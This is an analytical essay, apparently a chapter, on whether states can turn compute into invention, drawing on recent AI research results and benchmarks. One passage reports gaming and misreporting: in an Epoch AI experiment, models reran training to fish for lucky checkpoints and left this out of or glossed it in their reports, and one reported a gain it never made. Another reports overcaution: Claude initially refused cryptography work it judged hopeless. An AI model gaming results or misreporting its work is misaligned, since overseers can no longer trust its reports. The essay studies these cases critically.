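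The table uses Tadepalli's model to estimate how far extra compute would increase research output if AI could do nine-tenths of research and people had to do the rest. It uses Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and assumes that people concentrate on the tenth that AI cannot do.

| Automated researchers for each human researcher | Research capacity, compared with people working alone |
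|---|---|
| 100 | 68 times |
| 1,000 | 207 times |
| 10,000 | 315 times |
| 100,000 | 354 times |
| No limit | 367 times |

The first tenfold increase in automated researchers triples research capacity, the next raises it by half and the one after that by an eighth. In such a field, more computing power produces more invention up to a point, after which extra chips add almost nothing. To get more, a state would need more people who could do the remaining tenth, or people who were better at it. These figures leave out the parallelisation penalty. With an exponent of 0.51, a 367-fold increase in capacity would make research only about twenty times as fast.

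The ceiling is very uncertain. Tadepalli considers elasticities from 0, where every task is needed in fixed proportions, up to 0.83. In this example, the ceiling is ten times the capacity of people working alone at an elasticity of 0, and roughly 760,000 times at 0.83. The weak link would matter almost immediately at the low end of this range, but would hardly matter to any state for decades at the high end.

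The share of research that AI can do is also rising. Tadepalli estimates how fast by tracking the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The nonprofit METR found that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If so, one doubling would take AI from 90 percent of research to 96 percent and raise the ceiling about tenfold.

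In 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, the supply of automated research labour limits AI progress more tightly than the tasks only people can do. The simulations assume a fixed stock of chips. A state that can buy more chips can increase that supply directly, so the finding is more favourable to premise 2 than the weak-link objection suggests.

But the model assumes that a task's length measures its difficulty, so that an AI system able to do day-long tasks can do every shorter one. This assumption seems weakest for research judgement. An expert may need only ten minutes to see that an approach won't work, and an AI system that can program for days may still miss it. The task lengths also come from just 96 tasks in software and research, and the model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute needed for experiments and training.

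A weak link can also be part of the AI system itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose efficiency depends on two parts, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is rapid while that part gets better, then stalls as the other part comes to account for nearly all the cost. A part may also reach a natural limit. If the code that runs calculations on the chips already achieves half of the theoretical maximum speed, research can at most double it.

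### Eight times the code

Anthropic's figures show that AI can increase output in a single task more than it increases research output. According to *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of that code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

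Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as reading, designing experiments and interpreting results. If the two are moderately easy to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of one, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If half of the new code is padding or otherwise adds nothing, the gain falls to twofold.

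In the harshest version of the weak-link objection, coding and the other half of the work are strictly necessary to each other. If that were true, researchers could at most have doubled their output by leaving the coding to AI and spending all their time on the other half, and they would have had use for only twice as much code. The eightfold rise in code therefore means either that extra code can replace some other research work or that much of the code is worth little. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Anthropic reports that its staff now use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. Some of those jobs are valuable, however. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

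A gain of two or three times per researcher is still very large. But the company speeds up less than its researchers do, because they also need compute for experiments. Anthropic expects human review to become the next bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

### If compute can do every task

The weak-link objection no longer applies if there is nothing left that only people can do. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what would follow. Restrepo assumes that every kind of work, including science, can be done with some finite amount of compute, possibly a very large one, and that the world's compute keeps growing exponentially.

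Under those assumptions, every scientific task that could hold back progress eventually gets automated. Compute and scientists used to multiply each other's value, but now they simply add up, and a scientist is worth as much as the compute that would do the same job. In the long run,

growth rate of technology = growth rate of compute / *β*,

where *β* again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and *β* is 2, technology grows by about 15 percent a year. Before automation, growth in the number of people would have set the limit. The model produces no explosion, since technology can only accelerate without end if the growth of compute does too.

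This is the best case for the claim that states can buy invention. If an open society had better scientists, they would count as a fixed amount of extra compute, and their share of the total would shrink toward zero as compute grew. Restrepo's model has no term for institutions, but if free criticism or independent funding made each unit of research work more productive, it would also multiply the contribution of compute, and that advantage would last however much compute the world had.

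Comparing existing computers with human brains gives a rough idea of how far away this world may be. Restrepo estimates the computing capacity of the whole economy at about 10^21 operations per second and that of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. The world's computers would then match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, far fewer than the number of working scientists. But the capacity estimate dates from 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.3-fold annual growth in the total stock of AI chips. At that rate, capacity would grow a thousandfold in under six years. The comparison is also crude, since an AI system may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same research.

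Several things could weaken or break the link between compute and technology. Restrepo's model leaves out the parallelisation penalty, and including it with an exponent of 0.51 would roughly halve the growth rate of technology. The model covers physical work only if computer-controlled machines can do all of it and there is enough energy to run them. Compute could also stop growing exponentially.

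The most important assumption is that enough compute can make up for any shortcoming in quality. Restrepo defends it with the example of an AI therapist that lacks a human touch but knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. Tadepalli's comparison of Radford with a crowd of first-year students suggests otherwise. If there is even one essential research task that no number of AI copies can do, the pace of science will again depend on the people who can do it.

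## What compute has bought so far

Restrepo's model describes a distant world with enough compute to do every research task. By late 2026, AI companies had already used large amounts of compute on particular research problems and published the results.

Much depends on how anyone can tell that a result is right. Automated researchers mostly work by proposing something, testing it and trying again. Suppose each attempt costs *a* to make and *v* to check, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. A success then costs, on average,

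(*a* + *v*) / *p*.

Cheaper inference lowers *a*, the cost of an attempt, and better models raise *p*, the chance that it succeeds. If a computer does the checking, more chips can speed that up too. But if each check takes a week of an expert's time or a year of following a patient, *v*, the cost of a check, stays high however cheap attempts become. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each costs $10. If a check costs a cent, a success costs about $10,000. If a check takes an expert a week, a success also takes about twenty years of expert time.

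A check that is easy to run also has to be accurate, because if it sometimes passes bad results, a bigger search turns up more mistakes that look like discoveries.

### Proofs and broken codes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had settled it. The agents proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

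According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about a century. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

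The agents did the mathematics, but OpenAI's staff directed the search. They chose the problems and assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours by proving blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After this result, the staff relied on their research taste in deciding to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful ideas and share them between groups.

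Anyone buying invention with compute also pays for searches that fail. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, and more than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Of those other problems, OpenAI reported solving only Euler at the time.

The contribution of OpenAI's compute to the proof is harder to measure, because people disagree about where the method came from. Scientific American traces it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most experts omitted the outside force from the equations, assuming it didn't affect whether a fluid could blow up, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force alone might be enough to cause blowup. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began exploring their approach with language models.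 On 15 August 2026 they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about this progress and adopted the same method. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and only later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's unpublished work. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method. But according to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

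The dispute is unresolved. In OpenAI's favour, the official statement of the prize problem includes versions with an outside force, so agents assigned to those versions had a reason to try forcing even without a tip. But few mathematicians were working on that approach, and OpenAI arrived at it within days of hearing the rumour.

Even on OpenAI's account, the agents had more than compute to work with. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the approach. The rumour also mattered, because a problem that somebody has reportedly just solved is much more promising than one that has defeated everyone. A closed state with the same model could have used both the earlier research and the rumour, but only while mathematicians elsewhere kept publishing and talking.

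Governments have a more practical interest in codebreaking. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets one computer confirm that a message came from another. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that an international team developed it to keep signatures secure against quantum computers. It was a candidate to become an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

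Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that was feasible to find. Claude found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

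The whole project took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. The one researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices. Most of the researcher's advice was about managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. A government that wanted this result would have needed the model, one competent scientist and less money than it costs to employ that scientist for a year.

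Claude nearly missed the key idea. One agent looked into it and rejected it too early as infeasible. A second agent found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. Copies of one model therefore don't always make the same mistake, which is somewhat reassuring for a research director who has to rely on them for independent judgement.

Anthropic ran a second project with the same model, at about the same cost, but the result was much harder to check. Claude found an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best one previously known. Claude had demonstrated its HAWK attack with code, but nobody can run the AES attack because it needs 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, far more than anybody could ever collect. Claude took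 a week to discover the method, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

The researchers were not cryptographers, and experts might have finished sooner. Still, Anthropic expects people to become the bottleneck in cryptography research as models produce more results for them to study. Machine-checked proof could ease that bottleneck somewhat, as it did for Navier–Stokes, but it would not show whether a correct result was new or useful.

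The AES project also depended on a person to push for ambitious results. Claude at first refused to work on the problem because, it said, nobody could improve on the existing attacks. Later it pursued easy findings and proposed switching to a different cipher. Its supervisor had to keep telling it to look for something hard enough to be worth publishing.

### Better scores on AI tasks

In some AI research, a computer can measure almost exactly what the researchers want. Speeding up a program is one example, because a faster program is useful in itself. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times as fast. Anthropic reports that by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled researcher needs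 four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

They can also come apart. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which asks whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment had a floor, the performance of the weak supervisor on its own, and a ceiling, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

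share recovered = (performance reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in around a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, tested their own hypotheses and shared what they found.

If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents put in about ten times as many hours, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent's hour was worth more than a researcher's. The important figure is the price of $22.50 per agent-hour. At that price Anthropic could keep adding hours until the score stopped rising, and no laboratory could hire skilled researchers on those terms.

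However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind that Anthropic sells. This is a common danger in any large search against a single score, because the top score partly reflects luck. If all the methods are equally good and each is measured with some random error, the highest scorer out of ten will look, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations of that error better than it really is, and the highest out of a thousand about 3.2. Extra compute therefore produces both improvement and exaggeration, which can't be separated using the score alone. That may not be the whole reason the result failed to transfer cleanly, since small models can also differ from large ones in ways that matter.

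Researchers can test the winning method on a full-scale model, but this takes far more compute than the original search. If the method fails, the laboratory will have learned mainly that its low-compute test was a poor guide. Anthropic's agents solved the problem as people had set it, but setting it well was part of the original scientific problem.

### Whether the whole company got faster

Single results don't show whether automated research speeds up an entire laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, the nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete, studied this question inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores,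 training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure that Cunningham and colleagues used. Scores for Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its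 competitors do.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

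For the argument about compute, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact size. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments too. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to

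(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 percent, while doubling both labour and research compute doubles its pace. Once Tadepalli counts the likely growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. That would weaken the case that automated researchers caused most of the acceleration, but much of it would still have come from compute.

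*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's researchers must have become roughly ten times as productive for the company to improve its models twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in AI also comes from training compute, so doubling the overall pace through better algorithms requires them to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the company uses up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelve times.

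Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion.

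Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. If that was the reason, the company believes that rivals with their own chips lack valuable knowledge of how to use them. A state that bought the same number of chips would have to develop that knowledge itself, recruit people who had it or steal it.

The finding is also narrow. It rests largely on tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of the tests. The research group Epoch AI similarly warns about its own study that AI progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though some researchers described early signs that it soon might.

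### Experiments that chips cannot run

No proof or test score can establish that a drug works in people. Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is among the AI-designed drugs that have gone furthest in human trials. AI systems at the drug company Insilico Medicine chose the protein to target and designed the molecule. The company went from a target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, by early 2021. A mid-stage trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, followed 71 patients in China for twelve weeks. Those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20.

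Fewer than twenty patients took the highest dose, so the drug still needs larger and longer trials. If AI had designed it in an afternoon, the trial results would have come about 18 months sooner, in a programme that had already lasted around six years. Learning what a drug does over a year takes at least a year. Large late-stage trials also commonly cost tens of millions of dollars for hospitals, staff, drug supplies and monitoring.

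In materials science, AI can propose far more candidates than laboratories can make. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that an AI system had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. The same month, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need more than four centuries to make all the predicted crystals. A hundred would need about four years, but somebody would have to build, supply and maintain them.

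The check can also be unreliable. Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the Berkeley results and argued that the laboratory had not made any new materials. Its software had misread some of the X-ray patterns used to identify the powders and had mistaken known compounds for new ones. With faster robots, the software would have made these mistakes more often.

Chip designers can simulate a lot in advance, but a finished design still spends around three months in a factory before anyone can test the physical chip. A leading factory costs about $20 billion and takes years to build, which also affects the supply of compute. Anthropic says the pace of chip fabrication and electricity grid expansion could limit AI progress even if the models keep improving.

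AI can reduce the need for physical experiments. If a model predicts which drugs will fail, a company can run fewer unsuccessful trials. A sufficiently accurate simulation can even replace an experiment. DeepMind's AlphaFold did this for many protein structures, which biologists used to determine one at a time, often over months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. In fields without comparable data, researchers have to collect it first.

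A government can buy laboratories, furnaces and clinical trials, but it has to buy them separately from chips. The countries with the most of these inputs need not be open societies. China produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, which gives it factories that can make a new battery or machine part in quantity, engineers who know why the last version failed, and suppliers close at hand. If AI makes ideas abundant, the advantage in physical technology may go to whoever can build and test them fastest. Premise 2 would then fail for much of technology, but open societies would not regain their advantage as a result.

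### Finding and checking

The balance between finding a result and checking it varied widely.

| Result | Work to find it | Work to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup | About 88 hours, with some 10,000 agents | 17 hours for an AI model to write and verify the proof in Lean |
| Attack on HAWK | About 60 hours, including the check | Code that demonstrates the attack |
| Attack on weakened AES | A week | Nearly a month for two researchers |
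| Weak-to-strong supervision | 800 agent-hours | Automatic scoring, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models |
| Rentosertib | About 18 months to a candidate drug | More than four years to published mid-stage results, with larger trials still to come |

These are a few successes that companies chose to publicise, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects fail. They support a limited version of premise 2. Compute produces research most reliably when somebody has fixed the goal and a machine can check success easily and correctly. Much of what governments want meets both conditions, including codebreaking, faster software and parts of chip design. An autocracy with a strong model could order such work as easily as a democracy could.

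Vaccines and new materials meet only the first condition, because a ministry can name the goal but has to wait for laboratory work. People also chose the problem in all the AI companies' projects described here, and twice they had to redirect the work before it succeeded. In one case OpenAI's staff moved agents onto Navier–Stokes, and in the other an Anthropic researcher would not let Claude abandon AES.

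## Whether research taste stays scarce

Research taste is judgement about what to pursue, what to trust and when to stop. OpenAI's staff exercised it when they moved agents onto Navier–Stokes, as did an Anthropic researcher who refused to let Claude give up on AES. If good taste stays rare and only humans have it, it is a weak link of the kind Jones and Tadepalli model, and a state that keeps adding chips will eventually run short of people who can direct the AI agents.

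*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. A chemist uses strategic taste to choose batteries over fuel cells, and tactical taste to decide, after two batteries fail, whether to change the electrolyte or check the voltmeter.

Research taste differs from skill at carrying out a set task, since a technician can flawlessly run every experiment on a compound that isn't worth studying. It also differs from originality, because most new ideas are bad and a researcher with taste will often prefer an old one. A lucky researcher can seem to have taste for a while, but luck averages out over many decisions.

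*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen drew a similar line between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the 25 saw validation as the difficulty instead, because they thought AI could easily produce many ideas but struggled to tell the good ones from the bad. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found some of the 25 through personal contacts, so these counts don't show how common each view is in the field.

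### What a better hit rate is worth

Suppose two laboratories each run 100 experiments, and every experiment uses the same amount of compute. At the first laboratory, 2 percent of experiments lead to a discovery. The second chooses its experiments better, and 6 percent do. On average, the first makes two discoveries and the second makes six. To average six, the first would have to run 300 experiments, which takes three times the compute.

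A laboratory with a third of its rival's hit rate needs more than three times the compute to make as many discoveries in the same time, because of the parallelisation penalty. With the exponent of 0.51 from Parrack's figures, tripling the output takes nearly nine times the compute. Even without this penalty, a threefold difference in hit rate would cancel most of a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese one.

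One round of 100 experiments doesn't reliably show which laboratory has better taste, because the 2 percent laboratory will match or beat its rival about one time in ten.

*You can't skip exploration* attributes research output to the number of experiments, how much a researcher learns from each, and how well the researcher chooses them. Extra compute directly increases only the number, and it stops helping when a laboratory runs out of good ideas to test. If a laboratory has 500 ideas for experiments and ten would work, it will have made all ten discoveries once it has run them all. A second laboratory might also have 500 ideas, of which thirty would work. The first can't reach thirty by buying chips unless the chips also help it think of better experiments, and a million copies of one model may keep proposing the same 500.

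Unreliable tests make the problem worse. Suppose the laboratories' tests pass every good idea but also one bad idea in twenty. The laboratory whose ideas are good 2 percent of the time gets six real discoveries and about fifteen false ones from 300 experiments. The laboratory whose ideas are good 6 percent of the time needs only 100 experiments to get six real discoveries, and it gets about five false ones. Someone then has to separate the real discoveries from the false ones, and running more experiments doesn't change the proportion that are false.

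### Projects without a score to climb

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents work that requires taste. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model has learned to handle. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance of chips for experiments. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

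They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, so engineering was not the reason. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in unresolvable errors. The agents also had ideas at the start. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality.

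The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. Both began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small samples of hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped them when the tests failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that inference a "huge leap".

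AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. Extra criticism did little good because the agents failed to identify which criticisms were fatal. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

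Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This matters for premise 2 because more inference compute would not have helped an agent that stopped before using what it had. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave less clear evidence. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to properly test the one that did best. More money might have helped it, though it showed many of the same weaknesses.

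Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the reviewers reached clear verdicts, and the repeat with a different company's model makes it less likely that a fault in one system explains the results.

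*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI experiment with a measurable result. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the published method.

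On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15 percent. That small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method did not improve performance, although Fable reported that it had.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model during training). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Deciding which results to trust is part of research taste, so a state that ran thousands of such agents would need someone else to make that judgment.

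Newer models were probably trained on descriptions of the human method, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments, even though people had already shown that it worked. Part of the difficulty was therefore getting a good idea to work. An experiment that fails because of a bug looks much like one that fails because the idea is bad, and knowing when to persist is again a matter of taste.

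Epoch AI set the models a high standard by comparing them with a human success. Nobody knows how many human teams would have found anything as good with 3,000 hours of chip time, and most might have failed too. Fable's result may also understate what the model could do for Anthropic, which deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

### A contest with the direction fixed

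Prime Intellect, an American AI company, ran a larger test in which people had already chosen the goal. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 runs by 18 models. Each model had to improve the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, so that a small language model reached a set level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. The starting version took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Each run had eight advanced chips and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

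| Model | Developer | Steps, best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3,042 | 36% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba, China | 3,120 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 3,205 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3,234 | 8% |

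Almost every model found the same promising ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The models differed in how they treated the evidence. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after one unlucky run, or took their own programming errors as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models repeated tests that gave borderline results and returned to ideas that had failed, because a change that does nothing in one design may help in another. When Fable ran out of single changes that worked, it began testing pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together.

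The best models stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared runs after the same number of experiments. The two imaginary laboratories differ in the same way. Fable made more progress per experiment than GPT-5.5, so a state with only the weaker model would have had to run many more experiments to keep up, if it could keep up at all.

The ranking is only approximate. Two runs of the same model could end up about 54 steps apart after a day, so the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 doesn't show which did better. Prime Intellect also continued only the more promising runs. The contest measured only tactical taste, because nobody asked the models whether a faster optimiser for a small language model was worth having. Prime Intellect doubts that the winning methods would help train full-sized models.

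### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested how models make the smaller decisions within a project. It took sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them it found a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent.

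Anthropic had picked moments when it already knew that the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that the models had better judgement than the researchers. Even a mediocre chess program would often find a better move than a grandmaster if it were tested only on positions where the grandmaster had blundered. Anthropic acknowledged this, and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one. The models won only about 20 percent of the time in those cases.

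The two results together allow a rough calculation. If a share *x* of a researcher's decisions resembles the poor ones and the rest resemble the strong ones, the model's overall win rate is

0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*).

This exceeds one half only when *x* is above 0.68. The model would make better decisions than the researcher overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for people Anthropic chose to employ. Real decisions fall between these extremes, so the calculation is only a guide.

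Comparing one model with another is fairer, because all the models were tested on the same moments. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is therefore some evidence of improvement, although with 129 moments each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Another weakness is that the judge had the results of the researcher's choice but had to predict those of the model's suggestion.

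Baig, Joren and Benton tested an earlier decision, a laboratory's choice between proposals. Their benchmark, *TASTE*, contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Other researchers agreed with the experienced researcher's choice about 77 percent of the time.

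That 77 percent makes human taste look better than it is, because it covers only pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly and saw a large difference in quality. Before discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. After they talked in pairs, their confident judgements matched those of colleagues outside the conversation 68 percent of the time, but agreement across all their judgements was still only 49 percent. Some disagreements had come from misreading a proposal, and many more from different expectations about which techniques would work. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field, and more experienced ones might agree more. Still, the result makes it risky to rely on any one person's taste, including that of a research director who answers to a ruler.

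### Whether many trials can replace taste

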